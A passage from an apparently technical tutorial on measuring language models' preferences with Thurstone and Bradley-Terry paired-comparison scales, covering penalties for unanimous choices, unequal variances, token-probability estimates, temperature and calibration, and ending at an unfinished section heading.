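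Penalties also improve predictions when comparisons are scarce. Varin and Firth simulated tournaments with 20, 40 and 60 items, fitted the models to the early rounds and predicted the rest. With 20 items and few rounds, maximum likelihood did worse than a forecast that ignored differences in strength. Firth's penalty was much better in most settings, and the ridge penalty with their automatic choice of λ was the most accurate throughout. Choosing λ by cross-validation worked about as well. The simulated strengths came from a bell curve and even strong items could lose, so the results contained the information needed to set the penalty.

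Glickman's baseball example shows how much the distances change in such a case. He fitted all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League season, in which every team won and lost many times. Without a penalty, the best team, Milwaukee, is 1.365 above the worst, Colorado, which gives Milwaukee an 80 percent chance of beating Colorado. With a phantom player whose weight Glickman chose by cross-validation, the gap falls to 0.887 and the chance to 71 percent.

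The penalties hardly change the relative distances between teams. Without a penalty, Kansas City, a team near the middle, is 2.65 times as far from Colorado as from Milwaukee. Under the three penalties that Glickman compares, the ratio is between 2.55 and 2.58. A researcher interested in relative distances could use any of these fits, since they differ mainly in the unit of the scale.

Rankings are even more robust. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model and found that, with moderate noise, replacing 30 percent of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on how well it recovered the order. A modest number of invented results is therefore unlikely to do much harm if only the order matters. When every pair is compared and the choices unanimously follow a single order, all the penalties described here recover that order.

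A researcher can check which situation a study is in by fitting the model to all the answers, then again to a random half of the answers for each pair, with the same penalty. A gap that comes from real disagreement should stay about the same on average, while one that comes from invented wins and losses will shrink by about 0.7 log-odds units (the natural logarithm of 2), because it depends on how many times the researcher asked.

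## What do distances on the scale mean when the model hardly ever wavers?

Case V measures the gap between two items in units of the judge's own noise, much as a distance in paces depends on the length of the walker's stride. Shorter strides make the same road longer in paces. A more consistent judge makes the same two items further apart on the scale:

distance = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ√2)

Halving σ doubles every distance, and doubling all the gaps between the means would have the same effect on the choices. As σ approaches 0, the distances grow without limit and every proportion approaches 0 or 1. The result is a Guttman scale, on which the answers determine only the order of the items, so we could stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another without changing any answer.

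If the distance between two items only measures how rarely a judge confuses them, then a judge who never wavers places every pair infinitely far apart. If the items have positions that also affect other behaviour, such as how much the judge would pay for each, finite distances may exist, but we can no longer estimate them from pairwise choices.

A unanimous choice may also come from a rule. Mazeika and colleagues note that a moral constraint, such as a duty that allows no exceptions, can be represented on a utility scale only with infinite values. A model that refuses on principle to trade a life for money would give the same ten answers as one that places the life far above the money.

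### A more decisive model gets a longer scale

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives a real example of a scale changing length. The researchers trained models on invented documents to give them new beliefs or habits, then checked whether this had disturbed their unrelated preferences. They fitted a scale to each model's choices among 500 items and calculated its μ-decisiveness, which is the average over all pairs of

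|2P − 1|

where P is the fitted probability of choosing one item over the other. The average is 0 if every pair is a toss-up and 1 if every choice is certain.

If the items' positions follow a bell curve, we can convert this number into a length:

μ-decisiveness = (2/π) × arctan(τ)

Here τ is the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two items, in units of the noise in a comparison. The table gives μ-decisiveness as a percentage, with the typical gap we calculate from it in brackets. The researchers either trained the finished assistant directly on the documents or trained the earlier base model on them and added the resulting change to the assistant.

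| Model | Before | Assistant trained directly | Change added from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 (4.1) | 41.6 (0.8) | 73.3 (2.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 (1.6) | 33.4 (0.6) | 44.5 (0.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 (1.8) | 56.8 (1.2) | 63.4 (1.5) |

Direct training cut Llama's typical gap to less than a fifth of its earlier size. The distances would shrink just as much if training had only made the answers noisier and left the relative spacing alone, so the drop doesn't show that the model's preferences became five times weaker. The researchers sensibly treat it as a loss of consistency, separate from any change in what the model prefers.

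The same caution applies when we compare models. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose its favoured outcome in a pair 90.3 percent of the time on average. (Random answers would score 58.7 percent, because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.) Larger models were more decisive, so they would get longer scales under Case V, but that doesn't mean they care more about the outcomes. To compare models, Mazeika and colleagues use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the scale.

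### Adding up small gaps

We could still measure long distances by adding up small gaps, because even a very consistent judge may waver between items that are close together. Suppose ten gaps of 1 separate the top and bottom items, and we compare each pair of neighbours 100 times. The standard error of each gap is about 0.15, so the standard error of the total is about 0.48, or 5 percent of the whole length.

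A long list of items makes this easier. If 500 items follow a bell curve with the typical gap that Llama had before training, neighbours in the middle of the list are about 0.015 apart. Even the top two are about 1 apart on average, close enough for 20 comparisons to produce some disagreement. The way Mazeika and colleagues chose their pairs also helps. After an initial random set, their program looked for outcomes with similar fitted positions that it had not yet compared often.

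But the chain must have no breaks. If one outcome is so much worse than all the others that no answer ever favours it, its distance from them stays infinite, no matter how well we have measured the rest.

The noise must also have the same size all along the scale. If a model's noise is twice as large among disasters as among gifts, two disasters will come out half as far apart as two gifts with the same true gap. Distant pairs can't correct the error, because they are unanimous either way.

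Finally, the distance between two items must equal the sum of the smaller gaps between them. We can test this only over short stretches of the scale, where the model still sometimes picks each of the two end items, so we have to assume it over longer stretches.

### What separate variances leave open

Mazeika and colleagues' study of 500 outcomes relies on such a chain but doesn't assume equal noise. They compared 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, so each outcome appeared in about 36 of them. They collected 20 answers per pair, ten in each order, using a temperature of 1.0 in most experiments. They then fitted Thurstone's more general formula, which divides the gap between two means by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). It has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome.

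Nearly nine observations per parameter may be less information than it sounds, because a unanimous pair gives little more than an inequality for the parameters, whereas a divided pair gives an equation. We can't tell from GPT-4o's average of 90.3 percent how many pairs were unanimous. Four-fifths of the pairs could have been unanimous and the rest evenly split, or every pair could have split about 90 to 10.

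When a pair is unanimous, we can improve the formula's fit either by moving the means apart or by shrinking the variances. Suppose four items have a complete unanimous order. We could place them at 0, 1, 2 and 3, or at 0, 2.5, 5 and 10, or at 0, 9, 9.5 and 10. If we set every item's standard deviation to a tenth of the smallest gap on that scale, all three scales predict an upset less than once in a trillion comparisons, so we have no reason from the choices to prefer one to another.

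Under Case V, the same data would push the means infinitely far apart. With free variances, the means can stay at ordinary-looking values while the variances shrink towards zero. The fit therefore returns finite positions even though the choices determine only their order.

Divided answers between neighbours don't fully solve this. Suppose B beats A, C beats B, and D beats C, each 84 percent of the time, while the other three pairs are unanimous over 20 comparisons each. All the scales in the next table reproduce the three 84 percent results exactly. The last column gives the probability of the 60 unanimous answers under each scale.

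| Standard deviations of A, B, C and D | Positions, with A at 0 and B at 1 | Probability of the 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 39% |
| Near 0, 1, 1, near 0 | 0, 1, 2.41, 3.41 | 73% |
| Near 0, 1, 2, near 0 | 0, 1, 3.24, 5.24 | 34% |

Case V allows only the first scale, on which the chain of small gaps works as intended. If the variances can differ, the gap between C and D may be equal to the gap between A and B or twice as long, and both possibilities fit the data almost equally well.

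Letting the variances differ can improve predictions, as it did for seduction against forgery when Thurstone estimated each crime's fluctuation separately. But his students disagreed about most pairs, so their answers contained information about the variances as well as the means. When more of a model's pairs are unanimous, its answers contain less of this information, and separate variances are harder to estimate.

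### What picks the spacing

If many sets of means fit equally well, some feature of the program must determine which set it returns. *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, a tutorial that reimplements the technique of Mazeika and colleagues, gives an example. Its program starts with small random values for all the means and variances. It rescales the means to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adjusts everything for a fixed number of steps, with no penalty on extreme values. Where the choices don't determine the spacing between the means, the result depends on the random start, the path of the adjustments and the number of steps.

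Rescaling gives every model a scale of the same overall size, but doesn't determine the spacing between items. It also makes the unit depend on the list of items. Adding one extreme catastrophe to the list would increase the spread of the means, so rescaling would shrink the distances between all the other outcomes.

The tutorial asked a small Llama model about each pair of gambles only once, so all the proportions were 0 or 1. The fit matched just 72 percent of the choices it was based on, which suggests that the choices conflicted often enough to keep the scores finite. A more coherent model's choices would have conflicted too rarely to do this.

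In a later study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) deliberately removed almost all the noise by eliciting choices from seven models at a temperature of 0, which they describe as the original protocol. They asked about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. Each pair appeared in both orders, so nearly every proportion pooled across the two orders had to be 0, 0.5 or 1.

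Zhou and Ackerman nevertheless obtained detailed scales. When they paired outcomes from the upper and lower thirds of each scale, the fitted gap ranged from 0.31 to 4.23. Judges hardly ever wavered when a question was repeated, so these gaps must come instead from pairs where the choice reversed when the options were swapped, choices that conflicted with one another, and how the fitting program handled the rest.

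### Which findings need distances?

Many of the best-known results about language models' preferences don't depend on distances on the scale. The table sorts the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues by what each one depends on.

| Finding | What it uses | Does it need distances? |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted scale predicts 92 percent of GPT-4o's choices on new pairs | Which outcome ranks higher | No |
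| Fewer than 1 percent of triples form cycles in the largest models | The direction of three choices | No |
| In open-ended questions, the largest models name their top-ranked option over 60 percent of the time | Which option ranks first | No |
| GPT-4o discounts delayed money along a hyperbolic curve | The later sum at which it stops preferring $1,000 now | No |
| Positions correlate highly across languages and wordings | Relative positions | Barely |
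| The value of a gamble is close to the average value of its outcomes | Averages of positions | Yes |
| Larger models more strongly dislike reversals of preferences with wide gaps | The size of the gaps | Yes |
| GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life | The point where two fitted curves meet | Sometimes |

A shared order is nearly enough to produce a high correlation between two sets of positions, even when their spacing differs. The positions 0, 2.5, 5 and 10 have a correlation of 0.98 with the evenly spaced positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, although the last gap in the first set is twice as long as the others. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between positions fitted at different temperatures, which is good evidence that the order is stable. But correlations ignore the length of the scale, and they would stay high even if much of the spacing changed.

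Zhou and Ackerman's fits predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, with a low of 88.9 percent. These results strongly support an ordering, but they don't test the spacing, because any increasing transformation of the scores would predict the same winners.

Mazeika and colleagues say that a utility function is "unique up to monotonic transformations", meaning any scale with the same order represents the preferences equally well. On that definition, averages and gaps have no fixed meaning. An item at 1 is halfway between items at 0 and 2, but moving the top item to 4 changes that without changing the order. Their statement concerns preferences without noise. In their fitted model, gaps can have meaning only to the extent that the noise supplies a unit.

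### When an exchange rate rests on order

To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each good, such as some number of lives saved in a given country. They then fitted a curve to the positions:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the quantity of a good, and each good has its own a and b. Quantities of two different goods are worth the same if their curves give the same U. Mazeika and colleagues left out any good whose curve fit its positions with a mean squared error above 0.05.

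We can bound some exchange rates without the curve. If a model always chooses one Japanese life over five American lives, and always chooses twenty American lives over one Japanese life, the rate lies between 5 and 20 American lives per Japanese life. Unanimous answers cause no problem here because only the direction of each choice matters. Stretching the scale doesn't change these bounds.

Rates outside the range of quantities tested are much more sensitive to errors in the fit. Suppose that 1, 10 and 100 units of good X lie at 0, 1 and 2 on the scale, and the model chooses one unit of good Y over each of them every time. We can conclude from these choices only that one unit of Y is worth more than 100 units of X. If the fit places Y at 3, extending the curve gives a rate of 1,000. If it places Y at 5, the rate is 100,000, so an error of 2 on the scale changes the rate by a factor of 100.

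The axis of Mazeika and colleagues' chart for the wellbeing of particular people runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. Unless the quantities in the questions span a similar range, the most extreme rates on such a chart must depend on the extended curve.

The slope of the curve is hard to measure from direct comparisons, even within the range of the questions. It depends on the distance between small and large quantities of the same good, and almost any judge would choose saving 60 pandas over saving one. In Zhou and Ackerman's fits, larger numbers ranked higher almost without exception, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. The distance between one panda and 60 therefore has to be inferred from how each compares with other outcomes.

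Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. Nothing in their fit forces the positions onto such a curve, but a good match doesn't by itself confirm the distances, because an evenly spaced order can produce one too. If the quantities are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a program spaces them evenly because all the choices are unanimous, their positions lie exactly on a logarithmic curve. A good fit is more informative when the quantities don't rise by a constant factor.

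### Do longer distances predict anything else?

If a fitted distance measures how strongly a model prefers one outcome to another, it should help to predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether it predicts effort. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. For each pair of texts, one prompt offered an outcome high on that model's scale and the other offered one low on it. Three other language models then judged which text was better without knowing what the prompts had offered.

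The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for improvement, because text written in response to a direct request for more effort won 76.8 percent of the time. The size of the fitted gap made no clear difference. Each additional unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (95 percent interval 0.93 to 1.14).

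Even the order of the outcomes, which predicted new choices very well, had no detectable effect on the quality of the writing. The experiment is good evidence that these preferences don't work as incentives for writing, but it doesn't show whether the distances between the outcomes are correct.

A better test would use behaviour that at least follows the order of the model's preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models gave donation advice in line with their preferences. One could check whether the advice favours one charity over another more strongly when the fitted gap between them is larger. If it does for several models and sets of charities, the distances would mean something beyond the choices used to fit them.

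### Noise that doesn't measure closeness

Chawla and colleagues give reasons to doubt our assumption so far that a model wavers because two items are close together. They had seven models compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. For each task, they tested whether the choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. This requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two proportions.

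A single scale meets this condition whenever every item has independent noise of the same kind, whether normal, logistic or some other shape. The inconsistencies Chawla and colleagues found in nearly all cases were violations of this condition, and they were larger than sampling error alone would produce.

This result rules out Case V as an exact description, but it doesn't by itself rule out a model with separate variances. If A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, A beats B almost every time but beats C only 63 percent of the time, which violates the condition. But even with separate variances, the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle. Such a model therefore can't explain the cycle that Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old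 woman.

The mixture of orderings that Chawla and colleagues propose can produce such a cycle. For each answer, one ordering k applies with a certain probability, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability

P = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

Each ordering has its own scores u and its own α, the probability that a choice is random rather than based on the scores. Chawla and colleagues report that this mixture often predicts new choices better than a single Bradley-Terry scale.

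The effective count measures how many orderings each combination of model and task needed. It is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two have equal weight. The count was close to 1 in 9 of the 28 combinations. It was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B in the runaway-car dilemmas, though in simulations the method became less reliable with five orderings. The same model can need one ordering for one task and several for another. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a count of 1.00 for the car dilemmas and 3.12 for jokes.

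A divided pair means something different when a model's answers come from a mixture of orders. Suppose that a model follows the order D over C over B over A for 84 percent of its answers and D over A over B over C for the rest, without ever deviating from the order it is using. B beats A, C beats B, and C beats A, each 84 percent of the time. Case V converts all three proportions into a distance of about 1, although on a single line the distance between A and C would have to be the sum of the other two. The 84 percent measures how often the model uses the first order, not how far apart the items are in either order.

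Random answers cause a different problem by limiting how large the z-scores can get. If the model answers at random 4 percent of the time (α = 0.04), the weaker item wins at least 2 percent of the time, however far apart the two items are. Every distant pair then has a proportion close to 0.98 and a z-score close to 2.05. This has the same effect as capping every unanimous pair at 0.98, which spaces the items evenly whatever their true positions. Because the cap comes from the model's answers and not from a choice made in the analysis, it is easy to mistake the resulting distances for measurements.

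The departures from a single scale that Chawla and colleagues found were often only a few percentage points. An error of that size hardly affects the distance for a pair near 50–50, but it matters much more for a very lopsided pair, where a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 shortens the distance from 2.33 to 1.88. A consistent model produces mostly lopsided pairs, so its scale is especially vulnerable to small amounts of noise from the wrong source.

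Before using a model's remaining noise as a unit, a researcher should therefore check that it works as one. The most useful evidence comes from sets of three close items where the model's answers are still split on all three pairs. If the two neighbouring pairs each have a gap of 0.5, which is a 69 percent majority, and the outer pair regularly has an 84 percent majority, the noise works as a unit over that part of the scale. If the outer pair also stays near 69 percent, the disagreement more likely comes from a mixture of orderings.

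## Can the model's token probabilities replace counts of its answers?

If researchers can read the probabilities a language model gives to "A" and "B", they don't have to estimate them by asking the same question many times. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 both usually produce identical answers in ten trials, but their log-odds are 4.6 and 9.2, and their z-scores are 2.3 and 3.7. Estimating a probability of 0.0001 from counts with a relative standard error of 10 percent would take about a million answers.

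In principle, token probabilities can recover spacing that is lost in counts. Suppose a consistent judge places four items at 0, 5, 10 and 20 in log-odds units. With 20 answers per pair, all six pairs would be unanimous about 76 percent of the time, in which case the answers would determine only the order. The token probabilities for the three neighbouring pairs would be 0.9933, 0.9933 and 0.99995. At full precision, their log-odds are 5, 5 and 10, the correct spacing.

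### From answer tokens to a scale

The prompt first has to be worded so that the next token gives the model's choice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios and ended each prompt with "I choose Option", so that an "A" or a "B" would follow. Some models have several tokens for the same letter, for example with and without a leading space, and the probabilities of these tokens have to be added.

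The next step is to renormalise by dividing the probability of "A" by the total for "A" and "B". Llama-3.1-70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Renormalising doesn't affect the log-odds, ln(P(A) / P(B)), because the total cancels.

We then ask again with the options swapped and combine the two results. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) average the two probabilities, while Buchanan and Foster average the two log-odds. The two methods give very different results when the model favours one position. If the true gap is 4 and the position effect is 3, the log-odds in the two orders are 7 and 1, which average to the correct 4. Averaging the probabilities shrinks the gap to 1.86, just as pooling counts does.

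Finally, we fit a scale. Qian and colleagues use a "soft" Bradley-Terry model, which treats a probability of 0.99 as 0.99 of a win for one item and 0.01 of a win for the other. If p is the observed probability and P is the one the model predicts, each pair adds

p × ln P + (1 − p) × ln(1 − P)

to the log-likelihood. As long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1, both items in every pair have part of a win. The data then satisfy strong connectivity whenever the compared pairs link all the items, so the fit is finite without a penalty.

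A soft Bradley-Terry fit still gives very little weight to lopsided pairs. Suppose the log-odds are 5 for B over A, 5 for C over B, and 7 for C over A. No scale can match all three, because the first two add up to 10. The soft fit puts neighbours 4.88 apart and C 9.76 above A, close to the 10 it would give without the comparison of C and A. Least squares on the log-odds, which Buchanan and Foster use for their open models, puts neighbours 4 apart and C 8 above A. If the two methods give clearly different spacing, the log-odds don't fit a single scale.

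### One probability for many answers

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that token probabilities estimate the same quantity as counts, but more precisely. Their proof also covers models that write text such as "Based on the information provided, I would choose" before they choose. They read the probabilities at the first token that settles the choice, whose position can vary between replies.

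Once a model has written the text before its answer token, its chance of choosing an item equals the item's renormalised token probability. The average of this probability over all the texts the model might have written equals the long-run proportion of times the model chooses the item, provided the researcher samples at a temperature of 1 from the full vocabulary.

The gain in precision follows from splitting the variance of a single choice into two parts:

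variance of the choice = variance of the token probability + average of p × (1 − p)

The second part comes from the final random draw between the options. Reading the probability removes it.

To measure the gain, Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o whether it would buy Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. They kept Huggies at 30 cents each, varied Pampers from 25 to 40 cents, and ran each of the 16 prompts 1,000 times. To estimate the effect of price to within 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence, they needed 5 runs per price with token probabilities and 93 with choices. To estimate it to within 5 percent, they needed 16 and 383. Token probabilities reduced the number of runs about twentyfold with GPT-4o, but only about sixfold with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model.

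The two methods differed most with only one run per price. The price effect estimated from all the choices was −0.463. Estimates from a single token probability per price averaged −0.468, while estimates from a single choice per price averaged −8.75. The likely cause is separation. With one answer at each of the 13 prices used for fitting, the choices often switch cleanly from Pampers to Huggies at some price, which makes the best-fitting slope infinite.

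Their theorem concerns the average probability, and the probability from a single run can be far from that average when the preceding text varies. Suppose the probability of "A" is 0.9999 in nine runs and 0.9 in the tenth. The average is 0.990, with log-odds of 4.6, but each of the first nine runs alone gives log-odds of 9.2. For very lopsided pairs, the estimated distance between the items may depend on a few unusual runs.

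Token probabilities also don't remove the need to test different wordings of the prompt. Reading a probability is like repeating one prompt without limit, so it measures the choice under that prompt only.

### Temperature sets the unit

Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so log-odds of 4.6 at a temperature of 1 become 9.2 at 0.5. Qian and colleagues point out that if the probabilities fit a Bradley-Terry scale, changing the temperature only multiplies every score by the same number, so the relative distances between scores stay the same.

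Changing the temperature changes the ratios between z-scores but not the ratios between log-odds. For example, suppose two pairs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 at a temperature of 1. The second pair's log-odds are 2.1 times the first's, and its z-score is 1.8 times the first's. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities rise to 0.988 and 0.9999. The ratio of the log-odds is still 2.1, but the ratio of the z-scores falls to 1.65. Log-odds are therefore the better choice for token probabilities, although Case V uses z-scores.

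Buchanan and Foster give another reason to use token probabilities. Drawing a token in the usual way is mathematically the same as adding random Gumbel noise of size T to every token's score and picking the highest total. The difference between two Gumbel values follows a logistic distribution, so the two tokens in any one prompt follow a Bradley-Terry model. This noise comes only from the draw, so its size doesn't measure how hard the items are to tell apart.

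Fixing the temperature at 1 gives one model a consistent unit, but it doesn't make different models comparable. In Buchanan and Foster's fits, raising a portfolio's expected return by one percentage point, with its risk term held constant, moved the log-odds by 1.48 in Google's Gemma 4 31B, almost forty times the 0.039 in Llama-3.1-8B.

When a model writes text before choosing, temperature can also change that text, which can change the token probabilities of the choice. Sun and Zhang found that temperatures above 1 made the brands' shares more even, whether the shares were calculated from choices or token probabilities. Below 1, the choices exaggerated the more popular brand's lead.

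### Do the log-odds add up?

If the items lie on one scale, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. The main advantage of token probabilities over counts is that they let us test the spacing this way even when the model gives the same answer to a pair every time.

Suppose the model prefers A to B and B to C, each with a probability of 0.99. The log-odds are 4.6 for each pair, so the log-odds for A over C should be 9.2, a probability of 0.9999. If the model gives 0.999, the log-odds are only 6.9, a quarter less than the scale requires. Ten answers would probably be unanimous in either case.

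Four items give six pairwise log-odds but only three independent gaps, which leaves three checks on whether the log-odds add up. We can fit positions to all the pairs and plot the observed log-odds against the fitted gaps. Random scatter around a straight line suggests measurement noise. If the line flattens for distant pairs, the model's log-odds have a ceiling, and long distances will come out too short. Case V requires z-scores to add up rather than log-odds, which in the example would make the probability of choosing A over C 0.999998. The same data can therefore show which curve fits better.

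The design of a language model does not guarantee additivity. The model computes a score for the letter "A" in a particular prompt after reading both options, so item A may contribute a different amount when the other item changes.

Buchanan and Foster's results are encouraging on this point. They described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, and fitted the log-odds for 680 pairs, each in both orders, with the utility formula

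utility = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

The formula has one parameter for risk aversion, β, and the fit adds a second to convert utility into log-odds. In seven models with public weights, the fitted formula explained between 88.6 and 97.7 percent of the variation in the log-odds. Each gap in the formula is a difference between two utilities, so the gaps satisfy additivity. A scale with a separate position for each portfolio would fit at least as well.

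The remaining errors matter for distances. When a fit explains 88.6 percent of the variation, the typical error is about a third of the typical gap, and at 97.7 percent it is about 15 percent of the gap. Portfolios are also an easy case, since a model could subtract one return from another directly. It is much less clear that log-odds would add up for a kayak, a car and an asteroid strike.

Adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than the original two should not affect the odds between them, but in Buchanan and Foster's study it often did. They scored the stability of these odds from 0 to 1, and the models ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not.

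These scores make models with long scales look worse than they are, because the index depends on the absolute change in log-odds. Gemma's score of 0.12 corresponds to a change of about 2.7, and Llama's 0.92 to a change of about 0.16. Dividing by each model's own unit converts these changes to roughly 1.8 percentage points of expected return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama, though the conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages. Gemma's relative distances may therefore be more stable than Llama's.

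The order of the options had an even larger effect. When both options were the same portfolio, Qwen3-14B scored 0.001 for treating them equally, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 7.6. Without a correction for order, that gap would have outweighed most real differences.

The results for JEV are less encouraging. Denney and DiGiuseppe had it compare every pair of 80 survey answers and tested triples in which it preferred A to B and B to C. It preferred A to C in 98 percent of these triples, but the probability it gave that choice was at least as high as both of the others in only 80 percent. Additivity requires the probability to be that high in every triple. Some of the failures may be tiny, since the test counts violations of any size.

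### When the small probabilities are missing

Researchers who run a model with public weights themselves can read every token's score. Commercial providers often return much less. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns only the five most probable tokens for GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons first. Anthropic doesn't report token probabilities. JEV rounds its probabilities to two decimal places.

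Each of these limits can bring back the infinite distances. If the losing answer is missing from the list, it is easy to record its probability as zero, which is why many of Luna's probabilities are exactly 0 or 1. Rounding has the same effect, because any probability of 0.995 or more becomes 1. The largest finite log-odds that JEV can return are 4.6, the value for 99 wins out of 100, and even that is imprecise because a rounded 0.99 could represent log-odds anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. For the judge with items at 0, 5, 10 and 20, rounding would give 0.99 for the two gaps of 5 and 1 for all the larger gaps, so D would again be infinitely far above the others.

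In Sun and Zhang's own study, GPT-4o never chose "neither" in 16,000 replies. The option had no recorded probability in any of them, even though Sun and Zhang requested the 20 most probable tokens. The distance from either brand to "neither" therefore had no finite estimate, but the fitting program still placed Pampers 32 units above "neither", with a standard error of 47. This did not affect the distance between the two brands.

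A missing token still gives a lower bound on the log-odds between the two answers. If "B" is not among the five tokens returned and the fifth has a probability of 0.00001, then "B" has at most that probability. If "A" has nearly all the remaining probability, its log-odds over "B" are at least 11.5. Twenty identical answers would give a lower bound of only about 1.8. Analysts can use the 11.5 as a lower bound but shouldn't enter it as a measured distance.

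The problem is worse for ratings than for comparisons because more answer tokens have to appear. When Licht and colleagues had GPT-4o rate texts from 1 to 9, at least one of the nine numbers was missing from the 20 most likely tokens for more than 90 percent of the texts.

### Overconfidence

Even complete probabilities can be misleading. A model is calibrated if answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. Denney and DiGiuseppe measured the average gap between probability and accuracy, using human judgments as the standard. On pairs of survey answers about interest rates, with each question asked once, the gap was 0.145 for Luna, 0.071 for JEV and 0.011 for Qwen3.8-27B. Luna did worse than JEV on all eight tasks of this type, although averaging over both orders of each pair removed the difference on the survey pairs.

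Post-training may be part of the cause, since by OpenAI's figures it raised GPT-4's calibration error on a set of exam questions from 0.007 to 0.074. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite research in which a simple temperature adjustment largely corrected this kind of miscalibration. A temperature adjustment multiplies all log-odds by the same number, so if a model is overconfident only in this way, its scale is too long but the relative spacing is right.

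A temperature adjustment doesn't seem to be enough to fix Luna's probabilities. Denney and DiGiuseppe also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Luna scored below Qwen on all eight tasks and below JEV on seven. Adjusting the temperature can't change this measure, which depends only on how the probabilities rank the answers. Truncation may explain some of Luna's low scores, since answers with a recorded probability of exactly 1 all tie.

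Calibration tests provide little information about the near-unanimous pairs. Denney and DiGiuseppe sorted the probabilities into ten groups, so 0.99 and 0.9999 were in the same group. Checking whether 0.9999 means one error in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of judgments at that level. Preferences also have no right answer to check against, so the additivity check is more useful.

### Reasoning before the answer

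If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may settle the choice before the answer token. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o decide which of two chatbot replies was better, with and without writing a short explanation first. They measured the spread of probability over the possible verdicts as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation reduced it from 0.065 to 0.002 on one set of replies and from 0.114 to 0.012 on another.

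Sun and Zhang's theorem still holds in this case, but the saving disappears. If every chain of reasoning ends with a probability close to 0 or 1, the term p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so the token probabilities vary as much as the choices do.

Researchers can often tell a model to answer immediately, but this may change what they measure. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences slightly more often on one benchmark when it gave no explanation (90.5 against 88.6 percent), while several smaller models did much worse without one. The answer format can also matter. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, GPT-4o switched from one brand to the other more abruptly as the price rose, so the same products would have come out further apart on the scale.

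### How good are the scales?

Licht and colleagues checked their models' scales for three collections of political texts against scales based on human comparisons. For ratings, they weighted each number by its token probability. For comparisons, they averaged the token probabilities over both orders of each pair and fitted a Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B with five examples in the prompt. The rank correlation measures how well the model's ranking of the texts matches the human ranking. The error is the typical difference between a text's positions on the two scales, so it also reflects the spacing between texts.

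| Texts | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration in survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negativity of campaign advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding in congressional hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Ratings gave the better order in all three collections, and Licht and colleagues recommend them partly because they need far fewer calls. But comparisons gave smaller errors in two of the three, and did so in the same two with the smaller Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher who needs distances may therefore prefer comparisons even if the order is slightly worse. The human scale is itself a Bradley-Terry fit, so its distances depend on how often people disagreed.

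Overconfidence affects the spacing of the scores more than their order. When Llama-3.3-70B rated the advertisements without examples, its rank correlation was 0.89, almost as high as Qwen's 0.91, but its error was 0.29, compared with Qwen's 0.13. Llama had put nearly all its probability on one number each time, so weighting by probability left its scores bunched. When Llama compared advertisements instead of rating them, its error fell to 0.19, but its rank correlation also fell, to 0.83.

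Qian and colleagues found that using the probabilities instead of only the winners can even make the ranking worse. They had eight models with public weights compare summaries of news articles, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model either to the probabilities or only to the winner of each pair. For six of the eight models, the ranking from winners alone agreed slightly better with human rankings. Qian and colleagues attribute this to probabilities that contradict one another, since the models with more cycles in their choices generally gained most from discarding the probabilities. When they pooled all eight models, the inconsistencies partly averaged out and the probabilities gave the better ranking, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.47.

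### Asking for a probability in words

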